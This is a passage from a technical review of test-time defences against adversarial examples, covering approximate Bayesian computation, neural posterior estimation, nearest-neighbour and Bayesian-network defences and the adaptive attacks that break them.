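Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) can handle a large unknown if it has a simple structure. Nguyen (2026), in *On the minimax-rate optimality of approximate Bayesian computation in nonparametric problems*, proves that ABC can infer an entire curve from noisy measurements with an error that shrinks at the best rate any method can achieve. The guarantee for rejection sampling requires a number of simulations that grows exponentially with $K$, the effective number of summaries, though Nguyen notes that this number is sufficient and not proven necessary. For a smooth curve, $K$ grows much more slowly than the number of measurements.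 At one level of smoothness, 1,000 measurements need only about ten summaries. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every pixel independently of its neighbours, so ten smooth components would miss most of the perturbation.

### Comparing fewer numbers

The usual remedy is to compare a few summary statistics. The malware experiment used the 12 features with the largest coefficients in the classifier. With these, the ABC defence raised accuracy on attacked files from 52% to 66%, close to the classifier's 68% on clean files. Each simulated attacker could change one feature and had the motives the defender expected.

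Apart from random variation, such a defence gives the same output for any two files that agree on those 12 features, so an attacker gains nothing by changing any of the other 64. But the defender loses any information the other 64 hold about the file, including traces of tampering. An attacker who knows which 12 features the defence uses can also concentrate on those.

Fearnhead and Prangle showed that ABC estimates the unknowns with the smallest squared error when it uses one summary per unknown, equal to that unknown's average value given the data. The user can't calculate this average directly, since it is what ABC is supposed to find. Instead, they estimate it by simulating many pairs of unknowns and data and fitting a linear regression that predicts each unknown from the data. The predictions then serve as the summaries for a new ABC run. The computing is split about equally between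 this preparation and the final run.

For a photograph, this recipe gives 3,072 summaries, one for each number in the original. The defender could instead treat the classifier's output on the original, $p(y \mid x)$, as the unknown. With ten classes, that needs only nine summaries, because the probabilities add up to one. The ideal summary is then the average of $p(y \mid x)$ given the attacked picture, which is the answer the defender wants. To estimate it, the defender would simulate attacks on many pictures and train a model to predict, from each attacked picture, the classifier's output on the clean one. That amounts to training a new classifier on attacked inputs, much as adversarial training does, and ABC would only refine the new classifier's output.

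A white-box attacker can also target a learned summary statistic. If a neural network computes the statistic, small changes to the image may change its value greatly, as they do with the classifier's output.

### Correcting near misses

Regression adjustment, which Beaumont and colleagues introduced in 2002, accepts poor matches and then corrects them. Suppose the unknown is a single number $\theta$, and the kept simulations show that $\theta$ rises by $\beta$ on average when the summary $s$ rises by 1. The adjustment moves each kept value $\theta_n$ to

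$$\theta_n^* = \theta_n - \beta\,(s_n - s'),$$

where $s_n$ is its simulated summary and $s'$ the observed one. If $\beta$ is 0.8 and a simulation overshot the observed summary by 3, its value of $\theta$ comes down by 2.4.

If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, Blum shows that the tolerance can be arbitrarily large. Every simulation then contributes, and the dimension no longer slows the convergence. In general, though, neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted estimate is always better. Nott, Ong and colleagues (2018) report in *High-dimensional ABC* that in one simple model the adjustment roughly doubled the number of parameters that ABC could estimate acceptably with the same computing. That helps someone with ten parameters, but it is far too small a gain to take a defence from 12 features to 3,072.

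Adjustment can also produce impossible values. *Estimating demographic parameters from large-scale population genomic data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes adjusted parameters that fall outside the range the user originally allowed, and corrects this by transforming the values before adjustment. A transformation can also keep pixels within the brightness scale, but it can't ensure that a horse still looks like a horse after the adjustment shifts thousands of pixels by different amounts. The classifier's prediction for such a distorted picture may mean little.

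Another approach splits the problem into smaller ones. *Approximate Bayesian computation and Bayes linear analysis* (2011) describes a method that first makes a rough estimate of all the unknowns together, then re-estimates each one separately using only the few summaries relevant to it. It replaces the rough values with the better ones, keeping the rank order of the rough sample. This marginal adjustment corrects the range of each unknown, but the relations between unknowns still come from the rough estimate. Gaussian copula ABC also estimates every pair of unknowns separately, and joins the pairs using the correlation structure of a normal distribution.

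Nott and colleagues compared these methods on an artificial problem with a known answer, in which two of the unknowns have a curved relation. The table gives the error in the estimated joint distribution of those two as the number of unknowns increases. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Method | 2 unknowns | 10 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
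| Plain rejection | 0.058 | 1.418 | 3.036 | 3.663 |
| Regression adjustment | 0.043 | 1.078 | 1.474 | 1.737 |
| Marginal adjustment | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.520 | 0.515 |
| Regression, then marginal | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.335 | 0.344 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.039 |

With 50 unknowns, plain rejection mostly returned its starting assumptions and made little use of the data. The copula method's error stays flat because it estimates that pair of unknowns separately, so the other 248 don't affect the estimate. The test does not measure how well the method captures relations among three or more unknowns. Nott and colleagues also applied the copula method to the daily returns of 16 currencies, a problem with 184 parameters.

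A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of pixel values, and each pair needs its own small ABC analysis with its own informative summaries. The result would still capture only the relations that a normal distribution's correlations can express. Whether an image shows a horse depends on many pixels at once, so originals reconstructed this way could easily be wrong in the respects that matter to the classifier.

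### Searching more cleverly

Plain ABC draws each candidate without using the results of earlier ones. Markov chain samplers instead make a small change to the current candidate, run the simulator on the result, and keep the new candidate if it passes a test. Sequential samplers start with a loose tolerance and tighten it in stages, drawing new candidates near those accepted in the previous stage. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* names more sophisticated versions of ABC as future work.

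The obvious place for a defence to search is near the received picture, $x'$. If the attacker's budget is 8/255, every pixel value in the original lies within 8/255 of its value in $x'$, so the sampler can skip unrelated photographs. Searching this way with a Markov chain requires a model that can calculate $p(x)$, at least up to a constant, because the chain compares how probable the new and old candidates are. Plain ABC doesn't need such a model, since it can pick normal inputs from a collection.

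The matching problem also remains. A simulated attack moves a candidate by at most 8/255, so it always ends within 16/255 of $x'$. A tolerance of 16/255 would therefore keep every candidate and use no information about how attackers behave. Now suppose the attack moves every number up or down by the full 8/255, as the fast gradient sign method does. Even if the simulation starts from the true original, a single wrong sign puts the result 16/255 away from $x'$, and any tighter tolerance rejects it. If the defender is uncertain about the attack and each simulated sign has a 0.9 chance of being right, the odds of getting them all right are again less than one in $10^{140}$.

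Prangle, Everitt and Kypraios (2016), in *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation*, make the same criticism of Markov chain and sequential samplers in general. Such samplers look for the unknowns most likely to produce a match, but with high-dimensional data a match is rare even for the best ones. Prangle and colleagues search the simulator's random numbers instead. For a given candidate, they want the probability that the simulator produces something close to the data, and they estimate it in stages:

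1. Run the simulator with many sets of random numbers, and record the share that land within a loose tolerance.
2. Copy the successful sets, and change each copy slightly while keeping it within that tolerance.
3. Record the share that also meet a tighter tolerance, and repeat until the tolerance is as small as required.
4. Multiply the recorded shares together.

Direct simulation would almost never produce an event with a probability of $10^{-36}$, but about 120 stages are enough to reach it if half the sets survive each one. An outer Markov chain uses these probabilities to choose between candidates. In theory, if plain ABC needs $C$ simulations per sample, this method needs a number proportional to $(\log C)^2$, so the computation grows with the square of the dimension instead of exponentially. In a test with 25 observations, Prangle and colleagues ran this method at a tolerance of 3 but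 took plain ABC only down to 8. Plain ABC needed less computation at loose tolerances. *Rare event ABC-SMC²* (Kerama, Thorne and Everitt, 2022) replaced the outer Markov chain with a sequential sampler that needs less tuning.

The method requires small changes in the random numbers to produce small changes in the output. Simulated attackers often violate this requirement. The malware author picks the best of several disguises, so a slight change in the author's costs usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the whole choice. Signed gradient steps also change abruptly. Yes-or-no features leave many simulations equally far from the target, and Prangle and colleagues warn that such ties can prevent the tolerance from tightening. The outer chain must still explore possible originals, which for a photograph means 3,072 unknowns.

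### Learning from every simulation

Plain ABC learns nothing from the simulations it discards. Neural posterior estimation uses them all. The defender draws an original $x$, simulates an attack on it to get $x'$, and repeats this to build a large set of pairs. A network then learns to turn an attacked input into a probability distribution over originals, $q_\phi(x \mid x')$, by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x),\; x' \sim p(x' \mid x)}\big[\log q_\phi(x \mid x')\big].$$

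The loss is small when the network assigns high probability to the original that produced each attacked input. With enough pairs and a flexible enough network, minimising the loss gives the distribution $p(x \mid x')$ needed for the averaging identity. Training uses no tolerance, and a simulated input that nearly matches the observed one is as useful as an exact match. When an input arrives, the defender draws originals from the network and averages the classifier's predictions for them, without simulating any attacks.

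Neural likelihood estimation trains a network to approximate the attack model, $p(x' \mid x)$, then uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the model of normal inputs, $p(x)$. The defender can change $p(x)$ without retraining the network, but has to run a sampler for every received input.

Methods that fit a density to simulated pairs existed before the neural versions. Nott and colleagues describe one that fits a mixture of normal distributions and another, synthetic likelihood, that assumes the summaries follow a single normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the unknowns. They recommend such approaches when the same model has to analyse many data sets, and a classifier that receives inputs all day is in this situation. Sequential neural methods suit it less well, because they concentrate their simulations around one observation and would have to start again for the next input.

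*Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (Lueckmann et al., 2021) compared neural methods with ABC on ten problems, with up to 100,000 simulations each. The neural methods were generally more accurate, and sequential versions made better use of their simulations. But no method was best on every problem, and even the best left much room for improvement. The largest problem had ten unknowns, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on whole photographs. Newer estimators use diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into a sample step by step. These models can generate whole pictures, so large outputs are less of an obstacle for them.

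More worryingly for a defence, Hermans and colleagues (2022) found in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that every method they tested, neural or ABC, could produce overconfident distributions, which rule out plausible values. Averaging several separately trained networks reduced the problem. In the thousand-file example, an overconfident estimate of 0.10 instead of 0.35 would let the file through.

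Arce and colleagues call sequential neural posterior estimation promising for inferring the original input, but leave it outside the scope of their framework and turn to protection during training. Diffusion models that clean images do something similar to posterior estimation. A model trained to remove Gaussian noise learns which originals are plausible given a noisy image, so it estimates the posterior for an attacker who only adds such noise. A neural version of the ABC defence would replace the noise with simulated attacks.

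A network trained on simulated attacks to infer the original input would still depend on those simulations being right. Its training covers only inputs that the simulated attackers produce, and a white-box attacker can use the network's gradients to look for others. If an input is unlike anything in the simulations, plain ABC with a strict tolerance keeps no originals, so the defender can tell that something is wrong. The network still returns a distribution over originals, possibly a confident one.

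## Comparing an input with stored training images

A defender who can calculate how likely an attack on each stored image is to produce $x'$ can count every image in proportion to that probability, without waiting for a close match as approximate Bayesian computation does. Arce and colleagues use this idea in two test-time defences, which they call reactive. Both protect a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and both use the training set in place of a generative model of normal inputs.

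### A weighted vote

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the stored pictures and $\theta$ one complete set of weights drawn from the network's distribution. For that set of weights, the defence predicts

$$p(y \mid x', \theta) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, p(y \mid x_i, \theta), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x' \mid x_i, \theta)}{\sum_{k} p(x' \mid x_k, \theta)}.$$

The network labels only the stored pictures, never $x'$ itself. The received picture affects the answer only through the vote weights $w_i$.

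This is the averaging identity with the original restricted to a list of $N$ equally likely images. The true original is almost never on that list. For a new photograph of a horse, no stored image will lie within the attacker's budget, so an attack model that strictly enforced the budget would give every stored image zero probability. The defence avoids this by adding Gaussian noise to the result of each simulated attack, which gives every stored image a nonzero probability.

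The vote then depends heavily on the width of the noise. Suppose a received digit lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of 6 from the attacked version of a stored 4, and 7 from the attacked version of a stored 9. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, the 4 outweighs the 9 by a factor of $e^{(7^2-6^2)/2\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, which is half the brightness scale, that is about 200 billion to one. Reducing the ratio to two to one would take a $\sigma$ of about 3, or three times the whole scale. So with any plausible noise, the vote tends to go to the label of the stored picture whose attacked version is nearest.

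### Offline and online versions

The two defences differ in how they combine several sets of weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$. The offline version gives each set an equal say:

$$p_{\text{off}}(y \mid x') = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x', \theta_s).$$

The online version gives more weight to the sets that explain the received picture better:

$$p_{\text{on}}(y \mid x') = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{L_s}{\sum_{r} L_r}\; p(y \mid x', \theta_s), \qquad L_s = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s).$$

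Suppose there are two sets of weights and two stored pictures, a horse and a deer, which the network labels with certainty under either set. Under the first set, the attack model gives a density of 0.30 for turning the horse into $x'$ and 0.02 for turning the deer into $x'$. Under the second, the densities are 0.001 and 0.004. The probability of "horse" is therefore 0.94 under the first set and 0.20 under the second. The offline defence averages these to get 0.57. The online defence gets 0.93 because it gives the first set 98% of the weight, since $x'$ is very improbable under the second set whichever picture was the original.

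The online version follows Bayes' rule, except that it uses a stand-in for $p(x)$ and a finite sample. A white-box attack depends on the network's weights, so the attacked image is evidence about those weights as well as about the original image. The offline version does not use the evidence about the weights.

### What one query costs

Each query involves $N \times S$ pairs of a stored image and a set of weights. To save memory, Arce and colleagues use a random subsample of the training set, by default 100 images, along with 5 sets of weights. On one high-end graphics processor, the online defence takes 2,470 milliseconds to label one MNIST digit, while the same network without it takes 1.60 milliseconds. If the time grows in proportion to $N$, using all 60,000 MNIST training digits would take about 25 minutes per query. For small tabular datasets, such as wine measurements, the defended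 network takes about five times as long as the undefended one.

Much of that work doesn't depend on the received picture, so the defender could do it in advance. The network's predictions for the stored pictures are fixed, and so is the simulated attack's end point if the attack always takes the same path from a given picture, as a single gradient step does. A query would then need only the distance from $x'$ to each stored end point. For all 60,000 digits and 5 sets of weights, that takes about 235 million multiplications, or a fraction of a second.

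The storage requirement is harder to avoid. The MNIST training set takes up 47 megabytes. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1.28 million training images, which take up about 193 gigabytes at 224 by 224 pixels and one byte per colour value. Storing precomputed end points for five sets of weights would add roughly 960 gigabytes at the same precision. An adversarially trained network does not require any stored training images after training.

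### Attacks without a formula

For a single gradient step followed by noise, the defender can write the attack model down:

$$p(x' \mid x, \theta) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(x';\; x + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2},\; \sigma^2 I\right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$. This is a bell-shaped cloud around the point where the step ends.

When PGD starts from a random point, the probability that it ends at $x'$ is the total probability of all the starting points that lead there. To find those points, the defender would have to run dozens of steps backwards, which is impossible because the steps discard information. For instance, the projection sends many different points to the same place on the edge of the perturbation budget. The outputs therefore concentrate in some places and never occur in others, so there is no smooth density to evaluate.

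Adding Gaussian noise to the final picture restores a density, but this density is an average over every possible starting point of the attack. The defender can estimate it only by running the whole attack many times on each stored picture. Fixing the starting point removes the average but requires assuming that the real attacker starts there too. Without such a shortcut, the defender must return to likelihood-free inference and the difficulties of ABC.

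### Results on handwritten digits

Arce and colleagues tested both defences on MNIST with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. The table also includes MIX, their best training-time variant, which trains the Bayesian network on a mixture of noisy pictures and three kinds of single-step attack. The last two columns give the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit, averaged over the test pictures. Lower is better, and a classifier that gave every digit a probability of 10% would score 2.30.

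| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Neg. log-likelihood, clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Online defence | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Offline defence | 87% | 77% | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| Best training-time variant | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |

The reactive defences have the highest accuracy under PGD, but they lose seven to nine points on clean digits, and even there their log-likelihoods are worse than a uniform guess would score. Arce and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to oversmoothing, meaning that the defence spreads its predictions too evenly. The log-likelihoods suggest the opposite problem, overconfidence. The offline defence gets 13% of clean digits wrong, so if its correct answers added nothing to the score, its wrong ones would have to average about 78 each.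 That corresponds to giving the correct digit a probability of about $10^{-34}$. One would expect such extreme confidence if a single stored picture usually takes nearly all the weight.

The gap between the online and offline scores is also too large for the formulas to explain. The online probability of any label is a weighted average over the sets of weights, so it can't exceed the largest probability given by any one set, which in turn can't exceed $S$ times the plain average. With $S = 5$, the online score can therefore be better than the offline score by at most $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, but the reported gap is 6.7. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their settings or in how the software handled tiny probabilities, so they are poor evidence for the benefit of online weighting.

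The adversarial training baseline was weak. It had lower clean accuracy than the undefended network and only 14% accuracy under PGD, which training on multi-step attacks raised to just 15%. Another variant by Arce and colleagues used the same half-and-half mix of clean and single-step-attacked images, but added random noise to the attacks and reached 67%. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, their standard adversarial training reached only 41% clean accuracy, in a setup they describe as unoptimised. The table therefore gives little reason to think that a reactive defence would beat adversarial training done well.

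They did not test the reactive defences on CIFAR-10, and their other tests there raise a doubt about the attacks. One undefended network still labels 44% of pictures correctly under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that budget includes every change allowed by an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and the ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 0.0% accuracy at 8/255. Either the attack was weak or they measured the budgets on a different scale.

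### Did the attacks go through the defence?

Arce and colleagues call their attacks white-box but do not state whether they computed them against the reactive defences or only against the underlying network. The latter seems more likely, because going from one PGD step to fifty lowers the undefended network's accuracy from 32% to 6% but lowers the online defence's accuracy only from 83% to 81%.

The regression tests, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, support the same conclusion. On data about wine quality, PGD raises the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19. The online defence has an error of 1.11 on clean data, 1.07 after one PGD step and 1.11 after the full attack. An attacker targeting the defence itself should be able to increase the error at least a little. Alternatively, the defence's output may barely depend on the wine, which would be little better.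 Always guessing the average quality score would give an error of about 0.9 on the usual scale, and no attack could change it. The results are more favourable to the defence on the second data set, which covers the energy efficiency of buildings. Its error rises from 2.96 to 3.19 under PGD, while the undefended network's rises from 2.32 to 8.55.

A proper adaptive attack would have been feasible. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), by the same three researchers, had already presented a general method for attacking Bayesian models' predictions. The weighted vote is also a smooth function of $x'$, so the attacker doesn't need BPDA. In the example of the 4 and the 9, suppose their attacked versions are 8 apart. The received digit is then $(7^2-6^2)/(2 \times 8) \approx 0.81$ away from the boundary where the 9 becomes the nearer of the two. An attacker with a budget of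 2 can cross that boundary, but may have to keep searching if another stored 4 is nearer than the 9.

When a single stored image holds nearly all the weight, the gradient of the output probability is close to zero and ordinary PGD stalls. An attacker can avoid this by using the logarithms of the weights, which for Gaussian noise are scaled squared distances. If the defence draws a new random subsample for every query, the attacker also has to average over draws. At 2.47 seconds per query, fifty steps take about two minutes per digit, excluding gradients and repeated draws. This is slow but feasible for a few hundred test images.

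### Searching billions of web images

A much larger store of pictures should contain closer matches. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, tried this on ImageNet with up to 50 billion images from a social media site. They reasoned that an attack pushes a picture away from the set of natural images, and replacing it with its nearest neighbours in that set should undo the push.

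Their defence compares images by their features instead of their raw pixels. It runs the received picture through part of a neural network and reduces the result to 256 numbers, which are the features. It then finds the 50 stored images with the closest features and averages the classifier's predictions for them, giving more weight to confident predictions. The defence doesn't model the attack, so the search returns images that resemble the attacked picture, which aren't necessarily likely to be the original. The classifier labels the whole database in advance, and approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. At four bytes per number, the features of a billion images take up about a terabyte, compared with 150 terabytes for their pixels.

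In the main tests, the $\ell_2$ norm of the attacker's change was 6% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm. For an image of medium brightness, this is about the same as changing every pixel value by 8/255. The attacker computed the change using either the real classifier or a smaller substitute, and didn't know about the defence in either case.

| Database | Clean accuracy | Attack made on the real classifier | Attack made on a substitute |
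|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.28 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion images chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

The ordinary training set is far too small, and using it lowers clean accuracy by 29 points. Each doubling of the database adds a roughly constant number of points. At equal size, images with matching hashtags do 1 to 4 points better than random ones. The 50-billion database also used more heavily compressed features, so its row does not isolate the effect of size. Dubey and colleagues found that features from earlier layers lose less accuracy as the attack grows stronger, but are less accurate on clean pictures.

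They then wrote attacks aimed at the defence. One attack looks up the picture's neighbours in the attacker's own database and alters the picture so that its features move away from theirs. When attacker and defender had the same billion images, the defence provided only limited robustness. When each had 500 million images, the defence remained effective if the two sets overlapped little, but accuracy fell quickly as the overlap grew. These attacks took only ten steps each, so attacks with more steps might need less overlap.

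The defence therefore relies on keeping its database secret. Dubey and colleagues accept that this is insecure against a white-box attacker, but argue that few attackers could collect the same hundreds of millions of images. They also point out that many of the remaining errors are small, such as labelling a golden retriever as a Labrador. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter gains nothing from such an error, so an attack's success rate on ImageNet may overstate the practical danger.

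### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel proposed a smaller-scale method in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). At each layer of a neural network, their classifier finds the training pictures whose representations are closest to the input's. It then chooses the most common label among these neighbours across all layers. An attacked picture of a horse may resemble a deer at the final layer but still have horses as neighbours in earlier layers. The method also computes a credibility score, which is low when the neighbours disagree more than they usually do for normal inputs.

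Papernot and McDaniel tried an adaptive attack, with little success. It altered a picture until its first-layer representation was close to that of one chosen picture from another class, in the hope that the later-layer representations would become close too. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) noted that the attacker only needs enough neighbours of the wrong class, not a close match to any particular picture.

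Counting neighbours has no useful gradient, because a training picture either is among the nearest $k$ or isn't. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this sharp cutoff with a smooth one. Their attack chooses $m$ training pictures $x_i$ of the wrong class and looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda} h\big(\lVert f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x+\delta)\rVert_2 - \eta_\lambda\big).$$

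$f_\lambda$ is the network's output at layer $\lambda$, and $\eta_\lambda$ is the typical distance to the $k$-th neighbour at that layer. The function $h$ rises smoothly from 0, for pictures well inside $\eta_\lambda$, to 1, for pictures well outside it. Pulling a picture closer gains almost nothing once it is well inside, so the search concentrates on pictures near $\eta_\lambda$. *AdvKnn* (2019) describes another way to get a gradient, which is to train a small network to approximate the distribution of the nearest neighbours.

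On MNIST, deep k-nearest neighbours labels 98.83% of clean digits correctly. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, accuracy falls to 88.91% under the older attack and 17.44% under the new one. An $\ell_2$ version without a fixed limit fools the classifier on every digit, with an average change of 2.16. Some of the altered digits would mislead people too, such as 4s closed at the top to look like 9s. A credibility threshold strict enough to catch the attacks would also reject many normal digits.

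Sitawarin and Wagner assumed that the attacker has the training set, and observed that this set plays much the same role in a nearest-neighbour classifier as the weights in an ordinary network. The same is true of the defences of Arce and colleagues and of Dubey and colleagues. An attacker with a copy of the stored images can work out how to change an input so that it is misclassified.

A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved the attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*. The new version updates the list of neighbours and the cutoff as the picture changes, and makes several attempts that start from nearby pictures of other classes. They used it on deep k-nearest neighbours, on a variant that uses only the second-to-last layer, and on a reimplementation of Dubey and colleagues' method for MNIST. All three can appear robust under a weaker attack, but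 none appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network under this one.

An attacker can also fool plain nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels, which uses no neural network. In a test with only 3s and 5s and 2,000 stored digits, the classifier copied the label of the single nearest digit, and the smallest $\ell_2$ change that fooled it averaged 2.48. An exact method took 30 hours to find these changes, while a new attack took five minutes and found changes about 11% larger.

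That average is larger than the budget of 2 used in the MNIST tests of the reactive defences. The margin would probably be smaller with ten digits to confuse and only 100 stored pictures. Still, comparing pixels with stored digits might account for a good part of the 81% accuracy, especially against attacks computed on a neural network. A plain nearest-neighbour search on the same stored pictures would show how much the attack model adds, but Arce and colleagues do not report such a test.

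## Averaging over the network's weights

The reactive defences of Arce and colleagues average over a network's weights as well as over possible originals. Several researchers have argued that averaging over the weights alone makes a classifier hard to attack, even without an attack model or stored pictures. For a few years, a theorem and reported accuracy above 90% under attack appeared to support this claim. A narrower version of the theorem still holds, but the high accuracy came largely from mistakes in the attack code.

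### Many networks instead of one

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all of them. If $D$ is the training data, Bayes' rule gives this distribution, called the posterior, as

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before training, and is usually a normal distribution centred on zero. To label an input, the defender draws $S$ sets of weights from the posterior, runs all $S$ networks and averages their probabilities:

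$$p(y \mid x', D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x', \theta_s).$$

Here many classifiers label the same attacked picture, whereas in the averaging identity one classifier labels many possible originals. The classifiers differ because the training data leave the weights uncertain, and this uncertainty is unrelated to the attacker. Averaging therefore helps only if an attack that fools one plausible network fails on most of the others. If 90 of 100 networks confidently classify an altered picture of a horse as "deer", the averaged prediction is also "deer".

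Nobody can compute a neural network's posterior exactly, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose low points are the most probable weights. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for a while, records where it ends up, and repeats. In the long run, the recorded positions follow the posterior exactly. But the method is so slow that Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights.

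Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight. Training adjusts the means and spreads to bring this distribution as close as possible to the posterior. The method works for large networks and stores only two numbers per weight, but it ignores relations between weights and tends to understate uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. It keeps one set of weights and switches off a random selection of the network's units at each prediction, so each selection acts as a different network. If the network was already trained with dropout, it needs no retraining. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference both require training a new network, so they are test-time defences only in a loose sense.

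### Why averaging might help

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. Roughly, it must recognise every variation of an input that leaves the label unchanged, and it must become uncertain about inputs unlike its training data. The model then labels an attacked input correctly, or flags it if it is too unlike the training data. Gal and Smith tested synthetic digits whose true probabilities they knew, and found that the uncertainty given by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo closely tracked how improbable an image was, while dropout failed to do this in some cases.

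Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, object that it is unclear how to check these conditions on a real network. Their own argument relies on gradients cancelling out. Suppose inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ in a plane, all normal inputs lie on the horizontal axis, and a network chooses the label by the sign of a score. Training fixes the score only on the axis, so a network with the score $x_1 + 5x_2$ fits the data exactly as well as one with $x_1 - 5x_2$. At the input (0.3, 0) both scores are 0.3. Moving down by 0.1 changes the first score to −0.2 and flips that network's label, and moving up by 0.1 does the same to the other network. But the average score is $x_1$, which neither move changes.

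The theorem extends this to pictures, on the assumption that normal pictures form a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pictures. A very wide network, fully trained on unlimited data, reaches zero loss everywhere on that surface. The loss is therefore constant along the surface, and any remaining gradient points away from it. For each network with such a gradient, another network gives the same outputs on the surface and has the opposite gradient. Both fit the data equally well, so with an uninformative prior they are equally probable, and for almost every normal input $x$

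$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big] = 0.$$

An attacker who follows the average gradient from such an input has no direction to move in.

Real networks have finite width, finite data and an approximate posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that no rigorous test shows how close a given network is to the limit. The proof also has a gap. It pairs each network with an opposite one, but for the gradients to cancel, the whole group of networks with one gradient must be as probable as the group with the opposite gradient. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues later called this step a conjecture in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

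Using the loss is also awkward. A loss can't fall below zero, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum, so zero loss is enough to make the gradient vanish for each individual network, including ordinary ones that are easy to fool. Bortolussi and colleagues avoid this by proving a result about the network's output instead.

Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its average output at $x$ is a weighted sum over the training inputs, $\sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$, where $K$ measures similarity. In the simplest case, $K$ is a function $g$ of the dot product $x \cdot x_i$, and the slope of the average output in a direction $v$ is

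$$\sum_i a_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i).$$

If all normal inputs lie in a flat subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it, every $v \cdot x_i$ is zero and so is the slope, however many training examples there are. For example, if the corner pixels are black in every training digit, a tiny change to a corner pixel does not change the average output. But normal pictures form a curved set, and Bortolussi and colleagues argue only that the cancellation should often hold approximately for such sets. In a test with data along a line in a plane, the average slope away from the line was 0.013 for a Bayesian network with 512 hidden neurons and 0.12 for an ordinary network of the same size.

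Even perfect cancellation at normal inputs would not rule out adversarial examples. In the plane example, suppose we subtract $50x_2^2$ from both networks' scores. The networks still agree on the axis, and the average slope in the $x_2$ direction is still zero there. But moving 0.1 up or down from (0.3, 0) lowers the average score from 0.3 to −0.2 and changes the label. PGD can find these adversarial examples if it starts from a random point off the axis. At $x_2 = 0.02$, for example, the average slope in the $x_2$ direction is −2, so moving further up lowers the score.

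### An attack that did less damage than noise

Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on 500 MNIST digits with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Under PGD, accuracy was 97.0% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% with variational inference. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 0.1 reduced the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network's accuracy to 85.0%, so random noise did more damage than PGD. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished, but random changes that beat a gradient attack are among the warning signs Athalye and colleagues had listed two years earlier. The network's accuracy under PGD was also slightly higher than its accuracy on clean digits, which was about 95%.

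Feng and colleagues examined the published code, corrected three errors and attacked the networks again.

| Inference method and attack | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, single gradient step | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference, single gradient step | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

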